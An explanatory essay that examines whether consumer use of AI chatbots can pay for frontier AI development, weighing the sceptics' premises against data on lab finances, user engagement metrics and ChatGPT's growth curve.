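# Can consumer use of AI chatbots pay for frontier AI development?

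## The question and the sceptical argument

A chatbot is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in late 2022. Its competitors include Google's Gemini, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude. Each runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from enormous amounts of text how to write, summarise, program and hold a conversation. Companies that train models at or near the most capable level are called frontier labs. They spend tens of billions of dollars a year, but most users of their best-known products, the chatbots, pay nothing. Since 2023 investors, analysts and journalists have argued over whether this spending can ever be recovered. Much of the argument is about how many consumers will use chatbots, how often, and what they will pay.

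### What a frontier lab buys and sells

A lab spends mainly on computing and on the researchers and engineers who design its models and build products on them. The computing is for either training or inference. Training produces a model. Thousands of specialised chips work for weeks or months, adjusting billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts text well, and further rounds turn it into a useful assistant. Training costs the same however many people use the model. Inference is the computation that answers users' requests, and its cost grows with every message, whereas an ordinary website can serve one more visitor for almost nothing. Training and inference run on the same hardware, as the fund manager Sung Cho pointed out in Goldman Sachs' *Will the $1 trillion of generative AI investment pay off?*, so a lab can shift chips between them as demand changes.

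OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to press reports of its audited accounts cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing.

In Nathan and Grimberg's *Gen AI* (2024), a Goldman Sachs research report, the analyst Eric Sheridan lists three ways to earn money from consumer use of chatbots. Some users pay a monthly subscription for better models or higher limits. Advertisers pay to appear beside the answers that free users get. And a shop may pay the lab a commission when someone buys through the chatbot. Subscriptions came first and still bring in far more than advertising, which supplies only about 6% of OpenAI's annualized revenue (the revenue of a recent short period, extended to twelve months), according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). Labs also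 sell to businesses, either as accounts for employees or through an API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model for a fee based on use.

Much of the difficulty comes from having to pay the whole cost of training a model before it earns any revenue, and someone has to build the data centre even earlier. Brook Dane, Cho's colleague at Goldman Sachs, thought that no frontier developer could then skip the next round of spending without losing customers to a rival whose model had become much better.

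Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and brings in $2 billion over the following year, after the cost of inference. The model has paid for itself. But if the lab spends $4 billion that year training its successor, it is $2 billion short and has to raise the money from outside. A lab can therefore have a profitable product and a growing loss at the same time. Optimists see this loss as an investment, while sceptics doubt that later, larger models will attract enough paying customers to cover their costs.

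### The argument in five premises

Put together from its scattered parts, the sceptical case runs as follows.

1. Frontier development costs more than the labs earn, so it continues only while revenue grows or investors fill the gap.
2. The revenue that matters comes from consumers.
3. Consumer attention will level off or fade, because no use makes a chatbot a daily need.
4. The attention that remains earns too little per user.
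5. Investors' willingness to pay follows user growth.

The conclusion is that the labs cannot sustain the spending.

### Where the premises came from

The premise about cost is the oldest. In September 2023 David Cahn, a partner at the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, asked how much customers would have to pay to justify the data centres then under construction. His *AI's $200B Question* started from the $50 billion in annual sales that Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, seemed about to reach. Each dollar spent on chips requires roughly another dollar for the energy to run them, which brings the total to $100 billion. The company using the chips needs a margin of about 50%, so its customers must eventually pay $200 billion. Even with generous estimates of what Microsoft, Google, Meta and others would earn from AI, Cahn could find no source for some $125 billion of it. In June 2024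 the same calculation, in Sequoia Capital's *AI's $600B Question*, left a shortfall of $500 billion. *AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026) calculated that the required revenue had reached $1.5 trillion by July 2026.

These figures cover every buyer of AI chips, including many that have no chatbot. They describe the revenue that one year's investment must earn over its lifetime, not within that year, and they don't distinguish between revenue from consumers and revenue from businesses. Cahn's 2024 essay forecast cheaper computing for later startups and losses mainly for investors, rather than a collapse.

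Goldman Sachs published *Gen AI* in the same month, with the subtitle "too much spend, too little benefit?". Jim Covello, the bank's head of global equity research and the report's best-known sceptic, cited planned spending of about $1 trillion and asked what problem of that size AI would solve. He was thinking of companies that buy AI to save labour, and hardly considered chatbot subscribers. Goldman's analysts, for instance, had found that AI could update the historical data in their financial models faster than a person, but at six times the cost.

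The report soon gained a gloomier reputation than its contents warrant. Zitron (2024), in *Pop Culture*, called it "some of the most damning literature on generative AI" and wrote that Goldman thought the productivity benefits were likely limited. That was the opinion of Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist interviewed by the bank, who expected a gain of about 0.5% over ten years. The bank's own economist, Joseph Briggs, forecast 9% in the same report.

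The premise about attention owes most to the technology analyst Benedict Evans. In *The AI summer*, published in July 2024, he observed that most people who had tried ChatGPT had not gone back to it, and that surveys showed little growth in active users over the previous nine to twelve months. Meanwhile, companies were bringing forward huge investments in a technology that most businesses were still testing. In *GenAI's adoption puzzle*, published in May 2025, he narrowed his concern to frequency, wondering why so many people who knew how to use a chatbot did so only once a week. He left open whether time would fix this or whether the chatbot was the wrong product, and he did not predict in either essay that use would fall.

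The technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz made the more recent version of the argument on 1 May 2026, in *Are AI’s Consumer Applications Hitting a Wall?* (Kantrowitz, 2026). Kantrowitz cited figures from the analytics firm Apptopia showing that the number of people using chatbots each day had fallen in four of the previous five months, and attributed the earlier surges mostly to novelty, such as the fashion for turning photographs into Studio Ghibli cartoons. It may be too early to conclude that use has peaked, because Evans saw growth stall in 2024 and ChatGPT later had a reported 900 million weekly users, in February 2026.

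In 2024, Sequoia Capital made the sceptical argument about earnings per user by comparing AI products with Netflix, at $15.49 a month, and Spotify, at $11.99. It doubted that consumers would keep paying for AI without a comparable benefit. In February 2026, Evans wrote in *How will OpenAI compete?* that only 5% of ChatGPT's users paid, and that OpenAI was turning to advertising partly to cover the cost of serving the rest. That figure is already out of date. Five per cent of the 800 to 900 million users Evans counted is at most 45 million people, and Huxiu reports that paying users passed 100 million at the start of December.

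Hardly anyone has argued for the premise that consumers supply the revenue that matters. In 2024 it was nearly true, since OpenAI earned most of AI companies' revenue and ChatGPT was almost the only AI product with a mass public. Kash Rangan, another Goldman analyst, gave it some theoretical support in Nathan and Grimberg by calling the consumer market a leading indicator for the business market. Later events have weakened the premise. Evans says Anthropic has "close to zero consumer awareness", yet in July 2026 Cahn passed on a rumour that it had reached $60 billion in annual recurring revenue. Cahn also credited AI coding with opening a clearer path to paying for the data centres. Two years earlier, Dane had said that if AI ended up doing only coding and customer service, the industry was "massively overspending". Kantrowitz described business use as booming and said the consumer slowdown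 did not mean AI was losing momentum.

The link between investors and users has almost as few defenders. Sheridan came closest to defending it in 2024, saying that if no large consumer applications appeared over the next 6 to 18 months, that would be a reason to worry more about the payback. Covello set a similar deadline for important uses of any kind, but added that corporate profits were the better thing to watch, because profitable companies can keep funding experiments that lose money.

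None of these writers holds all five premises. Evans comes closest, accepting that OpenAI has a cost problem, that use is shallow and that few users pay. But Evans thinks OpenAI's trouble is mainly competitive, because rivals have matched its models and nothing ties its users to it. Cahn accepts the first premise but rejects the third, having predicted in *AI in 2026* that adoption by end users would speed up. Kantrowitz accepts the third tentatively but rejects the second. Other sceptics make arguments that don't depend on consumers. *Portents Of Doom* (2026), on DSHR's Blog, rests on the claim that AI companies have inflated demand by selling below cost and can no longer afford to.

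### Which premises the conclusion needs

A line of arithmetic makes the dependencies easier to see. In any year the sum a lab must find from outside is

gap = D − (U × m) − B

where D is the cost of training, staff and everything else that does not vary with use, U is the number of consumers, m is what the average consumer brings in after the cost of inference, and B is what business customers bring in on the same basis. The first premise amounts to saying that the gap is positive. The next three say that B is too small to matter, that U will stop growing or shrink, and that m is low. The last says that outside money dries up when U stops growing.

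The sceptical argument depends on a gap, and Anthropic has recently not had one. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which discusses the prospectus for the company's share sale, reports a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. The prospectus also shows about $800 billion of compute commitments, which are contracts or plans to pay for computing capacity in future years, so D will rise steeply and the gap may well reopen.

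The argument also depends on B being small. If businesses pay enough, the labs will carry on even if consumers drift away from chatbots. Showing that businesses matter is not enough to answer the argument, because their payments must also be large enough, which Covello doubted. A sceptic who gives up the second premise can still keep the conclusion by claiming that businesses won't pay enough.

Because U is multiplied by m, the premise about attention matters less than its prominence suggests. A free user who sees no advertisements has a negative m because every message costs the lab money, so adding more such users increases the loss. Attention could grow for years, proving the third premise false, and leave the labs worse off. OpenAI's operating loss for 2025 was $20.92 billion, or about $23 for each of the 900 million weekly users it reported soon afterwards. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s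 Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, puts the loss for the third quarter of 2026 alone at $13.5 billion. At that rate, the annual loss would be $54 for each of roughly a billion users. The number of users grew by perhaps a tenth, while the annualised loss per user more than doubled.

The sceptical argument depends more on low earnings per user than on use levelling off. If m rose far enough, a level audience would be enough, much as a mature television service can survive on its existing subscribers. Only a decline in use would then threaten the labs, but the third premise treats "level off" and "fade" as if they had the same consequences.

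The fifth premise, about investors, is stronger than the conclusion requires. The sceptic needs only that outsiders will eventually stop covering the gap, for whatever reason. The news of early December 2026 suggests that investors look past user numbers. OpenAI announced its 100 million paying users in the same week that the press reported it had cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion, with annualized revenue stuck near $50 billion for two months. If investors follow revenue, the fifth premise is false, but OpenAI is no safer. It would be safer if they were paying for something more distant. In an interview with the Big Technology Podcast, Cahn named the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work, as a force that keeps companies spending. Backers with that aim might tolerate weak consumer revenue for a long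 time, though only while they had the money.

Some labs have a source of funds that the first premise leaves out. Google and Meta can pay for training with profits from advertising businesses that long predate ChatGPT, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic, as Evans stresses, have no such business. So even if all five premises held, the argument would be much stronger against the independent labs than against frontier development as a whole. Google and Meta answer to shareholders, whose patience is also limited. Kantrowitz noted that Meta's shares fell 8.5% in a day after it raised its planned spending for 2026 to as much as $145 billion.

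## What counts as consumer attention, and how deep it is

In the sceptical argument, consumer attention means a person's voluntary use of a chatbot through their own account rather than an employer's, even if they use it for work. Its breadth is the number of people who use a chatbot this way, and its depth is how often they use it, how much they do with it and how long they keep coming back. A lab's user total measures only breadth, because it counts someone who opens the chatbot once a week the same as someone who uses it all day. People who barely use a service are unlikely to pay for it and will see few advertisements.

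### Ways of measuring it

The usual headline figure is the number of weekly or monthly active users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) counts anyone who has sent a message in the past seven days as active, so a single question is enough. Orland (2025) noted in *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?* that OpenAI also counts some people twice, because they use ChatGPT on several devices without logging in or have more than one account. Adding up the totals of rival services makes the double counting worse, since about one AI user in five has more than one app, according to Apptopia data that Fortune (2026) reported.

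A stickiness ratio, which is daily users divided by weekly or monthly users, measures habit more closely than a user count does. For example, two services could each have 100 weekly users. At service A, everyone visits one day a week. If those visits are spread evenly, about 14 people visit each day, so the daily-to-weekly ratio is 14%. At service B, 50 people visit every day and 50 visit once a week. Service B therefore has about 57 daily users (50 plus a seventh of the other 50), and its ratio is 57%. Both services would report 100 weekly users, though B gets four times as many visits.

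The daily-to-weekly ratio is the average number of days a week that users come, divided by seven. So a service whose 100 weekly users all came four days a week would also have a ratio of 57%, even though none of them came every day. The ratio can also rise while a service shrinks. If half of B's once-a-week visitors stopped coming, B would have 75 weekly users and about 54 users on an average day, and its ratio would rise to 71%.

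Messages per user is an uneven measure of quantity, since one person types a single long request where another types a dozen short corrections. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study of undergraduates' chat logs, describes a student who spent 141 turns working through ChatGPT's errors by trying one variation of the code after another. Judged by message count alone, this student would look devoted to ChatGPT. The study also found that students who encountered more inconsistent answers were less likely to stop using ChatGPT. Frustration may draw people in, but it may equally be that students who stayed longer ran into more errors.

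Minutes per day has the opposite fault. A better model that gives the right answer at once will reduce it.

None of these figures shows whether the same people are still active months later. Cohort retention measures this as the share of people who joined in the same period and are still active a given time afterwards. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026), a study of a hospital's AI tool for searching patient records, defines it clearly. The denominator is always everyone who first used the tool in a given month, and the numerator is the number of them who used it at least once in the later month, whether or not they used it in between. Because one use is enough, retention measures how many people came back but not how much they used the tool.

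Measured retention also depends on the choice of window. *Sports Agent* (2026), a paper on a chatbot for sports data, counts users as retained only if they return exactly seven days after their first visit. Someone who comes back on the sixth and eighth days but not the seventh is counted as lost. On this measure, retention rose to 2.39 times its previous level after an upgrade, while questions per user rose to 1.36 times their previous level. The developers withheld the underlying rates, so outsiders can't tell whether retention went from 5% to 12% or from 30% to 72%.

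### How many messages people send

In July 2025 ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users sent 18 billion messages a week, about 26 each, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by economists at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard. Whether that amounts to a habit depends on how many days a week people use ChatGPT. If everyone came once a week, 100 million people would send 26 messages each on an average day, and ChatGPT would be an occasional tool used in bursts. If 57% of weekly users came on an average day (a measure called the stickiness ratio), 400 million people would send six or seven messages each. OpenAI's headline count of weekly users would be the same in both cases.

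Use is also uneven across users. An average of 26 messages a week comes to more than 1,300 a year, yet 80% of users sent fewer than 1,000 in 2025, according to a figure Evans took from OpenAI's year-end promotion. The two numbers may not cover quite the same people, but the most likely explanation is that a minority of heavy users pulls the average up.

Evans converts this to less than three messages a day, then treats four-fifths of users as coming at most a couple of times a week. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, since someone who sends two messages every day also stays below 1,000 for the year. Many users also joined partway through the year. ChatGPT's weekly audience grew from about 400 million early in 2025 to over 700 million by September, and someone who joined at the start of July needed more than five messages a day to reach 1,000 by the end of December.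 Evans's claim that most people don't yet consult a chatbot throughout the day is better supported. He notes that even among American teenagers, many more use chatbots at most a few times a week than use them several times a day.

Chatterji and colleagues have the fullest evidence so far on whether use per person has been rising, because they had access to OpenAI's internal records. Their main sample is a random selection of messages that people on the Free, Plus and Pro plans sent between May 2024 and June 2025. It excludes employers' accounts, which suits a study of consumers. The sample contains 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the paper. No researcher read the messages; language models sorted them by topic and purpose. The team linked use to people's jobs and education only inside a "clean room", a closed system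 that gives out aggregated results.

The team used that sample to study what people talk about, and measured how much they talk by grouping users by sign-up date and tracking each group's messages. Messages per user were flat through most of 2024 and then rose. Orland dates the rise to two periods, September to December 2024 and April to June 2025, and connects the first with the release of o1-preview and o1-mini and the second with the release of o3 and o4-mini. After June 2025, the rate stayed level for three months among people who had joined by March of that year, and all the growth came from newer users.

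Orland links the growth in use to the models because of its timing, but that timing fits the school year about as well. Use rose in the autumn term and again before the summer exams, then stopped rising over the holidays. Of the adult users who gave their age, 46% were between 18 and 25.

### When quitters drop out of the average

Average messages per active user can rise simply because light users leave. Suppose 100 people sign up, and half send one message a day while the other half send three, for an average of two. Six months later, all the light users have left and the others still send three a day. The average has risen 50%, to three, although nobody sends more messages than before and the daily total has fallen from 200 to 150.

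This objection applies to the chart of messages per user in Chatterji and colleagues, which divides each group's messages by the number of its members who were active that week. But the paper also plots total messages by sign-up date, and that total falls when people quit. Among people who had joined by March 2023, the total fell during 2023, began to recover in late 2024 and was higher than ever by mid-2025, so those who stayed had more than made up for those who left. This is probably the best evidence that chatbot use can deepen over time. However, it covers only people keen enough to sign up in the first four months, and it doesn't show how many of them quit.

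OpenAI returned to the question in a June 2026 post in its Signals series of data releases. It reported that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the beginning and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The data are a 0.1% sample of accounts created between 15 October 2025 and 1 May 2026, with activity up to 31 May. OpenAI compared each user's messages in the latest 28 days with those in the first 28. It excluded banned users, people under 18 and anyone who sent nothing in the first 28 days.

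If OpenAI calculated each person's change before averaging, it avoided the problem above, because each person is compared with their own starting level. A subtler bias would remain. People whose interest is growing stay and people whose interest is fading leave, so an average over those who stay tends to rise. The post doesn't explain whether someone who quit in the third month counts as zero in the sixth or is left out, and the difference is large. Suppose 40% of new users had left after six months, and that they had initially sent as many messages on average as those who stayed. If they count as zero, the whole group's messages rose by half, and the remaining users must be sending two and a half times as many as at the start. If they are left out, the whole group's messages fell by a tenth.

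The six-month figure also covers fewer people than the dates suggest. Only people who joined by the end of November 2025 could have reached six months before the data end, so the figure describes about six and a half weeks of sign-ups. They all reached their sixth month in the same spring, just as OpenAI released a new image generator, which makes it hard to separate the effect of longer use from that of a better product or the time of year. The doubling in kinds of task is even weaker evidence. OpenAI's count is cumulative, so it permanently includes tasks that someone tried only once.

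Outsiders can't work out retention or messages per user from the data OpenAI publishes regularly. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, breaks messages down by categories such as topic and age group, and ranks countries by messages per person without giving the number. In OpenAI's documentation for the first release, every measure is either a share or a rank. The measures come from a sample of 100,000 messages a month, with random noise added to protect privacy. Privacy hardly explains why retention and messages per user are missing, because an average over hundreds of millions of people wouldn't identify anyone.

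Most of what is known about depth therefore comes from a company that is trying to raise money and chooses which figures to release. That is no reason to think the counts are false, but a percentage increase is much less informative when the company omits the starting level or the number of people who left.

Independent studies that follow users over time are small, and their results are less favorable than OpenAI's. In *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot, messages, conversations and days of use all declined over time in all three groups. Participants who had extra advice features and a weekly prompt to use them used the chatbot on more days than those with the basic version. A single-purpose chatbot is a poor guide to ChatGPT, which people can use for almost anything. Still, fading interest is common enough with new software that OpenAI should publish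 fuller numbers to support its report of the opposite.

### Minutes per day, and the comparison with search and social media

Estimates of time spent come from analytics firms, not from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) reports that people who used the ChatGPT app in November 2025 spent 17 minutes a day in it, about 6% more than in March, while Gemini's users spent 11 minutes, up roughly 120%. ChatGPT's November figure was 10% below July's, according to tech.az. Together these figures imply about 16 minutes a day in March, 19 in July and 17 in November, so whether time in ChatGPT grew or shrank depends on the starting month.

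Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that time per ChatGPT user fell by 6.4% between June and December 2025. Among the heaviest tenth of users, it fell from 148 minutes a day to 139. At 139 minutes, that tenth contributes about 14 minutes to the average across all users. The overall average is 17 minutes, so the other nine-tenths spend about three or four minutes each. This calculation is rough because the 139-minute and 17-minute figures come from different estimates, but it fits the message counts, in which a small group uses the app heavily and most people use it lightly. Claude users' time in the app rose by 283% over the same six months. In January 2026 they averaged 34.7 minutes on the days they used it, the most for any chatbot in Apptopia's data, though Claude has far fewer users than ChatGPT.

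The more recent figures are totals. In June 2026 the market-research firm Sensor Tower (2026) projected that people would spend 36 billion hours in generative AI apps in the first half of the year, up from 17.2 billion a year earlier. The doubling could come from more users, more time per user, or both, but the total can still be used to estimate a rough ceiling on average time per user. The ChatGPT app alone reached a billion monthly users in May. Dividing all 36 billion hours among them, including the hours spent in rival apps, gives about 12 minutes a day each. That leaves out use in browsers, which came to another 23 billion hours in the first quarter. At that pace, people spend more time on the web than in the apps, and including it raises the ceiling to about 27 minutes a day.

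Search is a fairer comparison for chatbots than social media. People spend far more time on social media than on chatbots, and surveys of internet users commonly put social media use at over two hours a day, spread across several services. But social networks make money by holding people's attention, which chatbots don't need to do. Someone looking for a plumber may spend only twenty seconds on Google, and that may be the most valuable time an advertiser can buy.

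Google said in March 2025 that it handled an average of 14 billion searches a day. Orland reported that by late June ChatGPT was receiving over 2.6 billion messages a day. That was nearly a fifth as many, less than three years after ChatGPT's release. The comparison somewhat overstates ChatGPT's use relative to search, because many messages are follow-ups ("shorter", "try again") to a request that would have been a single search. But one conversation may also replace several searches. Still, ChatGPT is much closer to search in number of uses than it is to social media in hours.

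### Accidental users and absent ones

Meta has put its assistant inside WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, and claims it has a billion monthly users. Epoch AI notes that it's hard to know how many of them meant to use it and how many triggered it once by accident. An accidental tap can still count toward monthly active users, but it isn't attention, because the person didn't choose to use the assistant.

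The stickiness ratio, of daily to monthly users, can reveal some accidental use. If 500 million people each open the assistant by accident on one day a month, they add 500 million to the monthly count but only about 17 million to the daily one, so the ratio is very low. Retention is less useful than it seems, because the button is in the same place next month and a person who hits it by mistake again counts as retained. A higher threshold works better, since few people make that mistake on three different days in a month. *Sports Agent* includes the share of users who were active on at least three different days.

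Minutes in the Gemini app, by contrast, leave out a lot of intentional use. According to tech.az, Americans with Android phones use Gemini through the operating system twice as much as through the separate app.

Message counts and time spent are less reliable measures of interest when people use agents, which are programs that carry out a task by themselves over minutes or hours. Someone might ask an agent in the evening to compare insurance policies and read the result at breakfast. That takes one message and perhaps two minutes of attention, whereas an ordinary chat could have taken forty messages. This person may depend on the service more than before and be more willing to pay for it, although an advertiser would have little chance to reach them.

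For business customers, OpenAI measures depth by output tokens, the word fragments that a model produces. In June the top tenth of firms generated 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*. The company calls tokens an imperfect measure of value, because a short response can be worth more than a long one. Tokens are an even worse measure of consumers' attention, because they track what the lab spends on inference, and an agent can produce many of them by running all night without making progress.

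*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* used tasks per active day to identify its heaviest users. This measure suits agents better, provided that a day counts as active only if the person used the product themselves. Otherwise, someone who forgot to switch off an agent scheduled to run every morning would count as a daily user.

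## How to tell a plateau from a pause in growth

A plateau is a lasting end to growth in use. At first it looks the same as a pause, and people have confused the two since ChatGPT's first year. Fortune (2023) reported in July that visits to ChatGPT's website had fallen 9.7% in June, according to estimates by the web analytics firm Similarweb, and suggested that people might be getting a little tired of chatbots. About a third of that fall occurred because June is a day shorter than May. ChatGPT had passed 100 million monthly users a few months earlier, and in September 2026 it had 1.2 billion weekly users.

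### Four causes of a slowdown

Saturation occurs when nearly everyone who wants a service already uses it, so few new people join but existing users stay. When a service attracts people through novelty, many join at once and most leave soon afterwards. Seasonal dips occur when students are on holiday and offices close at the end of the year, and they reverse by themselves. A service can also lose users to rivals while chatbot use as a whole keeps growing.

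| Cause | People joining | People leaving | Use of all chatbots | What usually follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Fewer and fewer | Few | Level | Use stays level |
| Fading novelty | A surge, then a drop | Many, soon after joining | Falls back | Use settles lower |
| Season | A dip | Many, but they return | Dips | Use recovers in weeks or months |
| Loss to rivals | A dip | Many, to another chatbot | Keeps growing | Depends on the rivals |

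These causes overlap, as they did in the winter of 2025–26. ChatGPT's website had 5.84 billion visits in November 2025, 5.21% fewer than in October, according to Similarweb figures that AIgazine published. All ten of the largest websites lost visits that month, and Google lost 3.57%. November is a day shorter than October, which alone would reduce visits by 3.2%, enough to explain nearly all of Google's loss and more than half of ChatGPT's.

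ChatGPT's visits fell another 5.59% in December, Fortune reported, even though December is a day longer than November. The Technology Express' *ChatGPT Traffic Slips as Google Gemini Gains Ground* reports that daily visits fell from close to 200 million in early December to roughly 158 million some weeks later. Holidays must explain part of this, and visits recovered somewhat in January. But Gemini's users were on holiday too, and its visits kept growing over the same weeks, to an estimated 55 to 60 million a day. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's market share falls to 68 percent as Gemini closes in* reports that daily visits to all AI tools together had dipped only slightly by 25 December. ChatGPT was probably losing visits to rivals as well as to the holidays.

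Over a longer period, ChatGPT grew even as it lost share to rivals. TNW's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* reports that visits to generative AI websites rose 70%, to 9.5 billion a month. ChatGPT's share of such visits fell from about 76% in June 2025 to 53% in May 2026, according to Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026*. If the two figures cover the same year, ChatGPT's own visits still rose by almost a fifth.

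Website visits are a poor way to tell whether a chatbot's growth has plateaued. Epoch AI found that ChatGPT's web traffic grew about 1.5 times in the year to November 2025, while its weekly users roughly tripled. Web traffic did not grow after September 2025. Traffic probably grew more slowly than users because people moved from the website to the app, which Similarweb's traffic figures leave out.

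Some losses to rivals can be dated to a particular day. On 28 February 2026, the day after OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon, people uninstalled the ChatGPT app about four times as often as the day before, according to Sensor Tower data in TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). Claude became the top free app on the iPhone. Yet by May the ChatGPT app had 62% more monthly users than a year earlier, so the boycott had little visible effect on the total.

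### The logistic curve

The usual mathematical model of saturation is the logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S:

U(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

Here U(t) is the number of users at time t, K is the ceiling, r is the service's growth rate when it is still tiny, and t0 is the time when it reaches half the ceiling. At the start, nearly everyone who hears about the service is a possible new user, so growth is close to exponential. Later, more and more of the people who hear about it already use it.

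The number of users added per unit of time is

dU/dt = r × U × (1 − U/K)

and dividing both sides by U gives the growth per existing user:

(dU/dt) / U = r × (1 − U/K)

In the second formula, growth per user falls in a straight line as U rises. It starts near r, drops to half of r when the service is halfway to its ceiling, K, and reaches zero when U equals K. Measuring growth at two different sizes is therefore enough to draw the line and find the ceiling long before the service reaches it.

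On this curve, the number of people joining each month peaks when the service reaches half its ceiling, then falls. Shrinking monthly gains therefore don't show that a service is near its ceiling, because they begin when about half of its eventual users have yet to join.

### A forecast for ChatGPT, and why it failed

According to Epoch AI, ChatGPT grew from under 400 million weekly users in January 2025 to nearly 800 million in August. It added about 50 million a month, or 8.3% of the 600 million midpoint. In late February 2026, OpenAI announced more than 900 million weekly users, a figure it had not given publicly before, according to Search Engine Land. Growth since August had slowed to about 17 million a month, or 2.0% of the 850 million midpoint.

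Growth per user fell by 6.3 percentage points while the audience at the midpoint grew by 250 million, or about 2.5 points for every 100 million users. If it kept falling at that rate, the remaining 2.0 points would be gone after another 80 million users, and the audience would stop growing near 930 million. An analyst who relied on this curve in March 2026 would have concluded that ChatGPT had already reached 97% of its final size.

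ChatGPT passed that ceiling within months. By 29 July it had almost 1 billion weekly users, according to internal figures obtained by The Information and cited in TNW's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). Two days later, OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) reported "more than one billion active users". That count also includes users of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and ChatGPT Work, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). These products can't add many users to the total, since ChatGPT alone had almost a billion that week. On 29 September, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users.

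| Period | Users added per month | Midpoint | Growth per user per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to August 2025 | 50 million | 600 million | 8.3% |
| August 2025 to February 2026 | 17 million | 850 million | 2.0% |
| February to July 2026 | 20 million | 950 million | 2.1% |
| End of July to end of September 2026 | 100 million | 1,100 million | 9.1% |

If growth followed a logistic curve, the values in the last column would only fall. But they stopped falling in the spring of 2026, and by September the value was higher than at the start.

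One weakness of the forecast is that a straight line fits any two points perfectly, so the quality of the fit could not show whether the forecast was reliable. Other points give other ceilings. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion* collects OpenAI's own announcements: 500 million at the end of March 2025, 700 million in August and 800 million in October. The August figure is well below Epoch AI's. Someone who drew the line through those two intervals in October 2025 would have forecast a ceiling of about 1.35 billion.

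Rounding also affects the forecast. If "more than 900 million" meant 940 million, that alone would raise the forecast from 930 million to about 1 billion.

A deeper problem is that the ceiling, K, is fixed. K stands for everyone who would ever use the service, and a better model, a cheaper plan or support for another language can enlarge that group. The ceiling also differs between countries. In rich countries, three in ten people online used ChatGPT in a given week by the middle of 2025, according to Epoch AI, whereas the number of daily users in India grew sevenfold in a year, until India had over twice as many users as the United States. The total across such countries is a sum of several S-curves with different ceilings and starting dates. Its growth can slow as one group of countries nears its ceiling, then speed up again as use grows quickly in another.

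The slowdown may have been a pause rather than saturation. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*, which summarises The Information's report, says that growth slowed in the autumn of 2025 after a user backlash against GPT-5 and because of stronger competition. A company can fix a disappointing model, but the logistic curve has no term for that, so an analyst who fits it to a bad six months will mistake the slowdown for an approaching ceiling.

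It is less clear why growth then returned so strongly. OpenAI had a new model, GPT-6 Astra, by early September, and students in much of the world went back to class. If the return to class was the main reason, much of the jump was seasonal. Comparing each figure with one from about the same time a year earlier removes most of this effect. ChatGPT had 43% more weekly users at the end of July 2026 than in August 2025, and 50% more at the end of September 2026 than in early October 2025. The yearly growth rate rose over the summer, so the school calendar can't be the only cause.

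### The evidence for a plateau

Sceptics had at least three reasons in the spring of 2026 to think growth had plateaued, and the best known was that OpenAI had missed its goal for ChatGPT users. When OpenAI had 250 million users, it aimed for 1 billion within the next year, according to GZERO Media. That required growth of about 12% a month for twelve months. At the end of 2025 the total was somewhere between October's 800 million and February's 900 million, and ChatGPT reached the goal seven months late. TNW calls the delay the first real sign that even the leader in consumer AI was struggling to meet its own forecasts. The delay is good evidence that growth was slower than OpenAI had planned, but it doesn't show a plateau, because the number of users more than tripled over the period the goal covered.

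Apptopia's data are harder to dismiss because they cover chatbots as a group, so people moving from ChatGPT to Gemini would not change the total. Kantrowitz quotes Adam Blacker of Apptopia as saying that daily active users fell in four of the five months from December 2025 to April 2026. Blacker gave the number of falls but not their size, so one large gain could have outweighed four small losses. Even if use had no trend, four or more falls in five months would happen by chance about one time in five. Still, the falls are evidence against steady growth, and holidays would be an obvious explanation only for a fall in December.

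These figures are compatible with OpenAI's, since Apptopia counted people per day and OpenAI counts them per week. From February to July, ChatGPT's weekly total rose by about 20 million a month. If both counts are right, more people were using chatbots each week, but the average user came on fewer days. Alternatively, Apptopia's estimates may be off, or may leave out people who use AI inside a search engine or a phone's operating system. Kantrowitz's description of growth as having "flatlined" fits daily use in those months, but not the number of people who used ChatGPT at least once a week.

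The third piece of evidence comes from Epoch AI's polling with Blue Rose Research, which asked American adults how often they used AI tools. The share who said at least "once or twice a week" was 36.5% in June and July 2025, 37.0% from mid-July to August and 38.9% in November. Epoch AI calls this essentially flat. If each wave sampled 2,000 people, a typical size, chance alone could produce a three-point difference between two waves, so the small rise may not be real. Nor did usage visibly jump when people returned to school and work in the autumn. These polls are probably the best sign of saturation in any large market.

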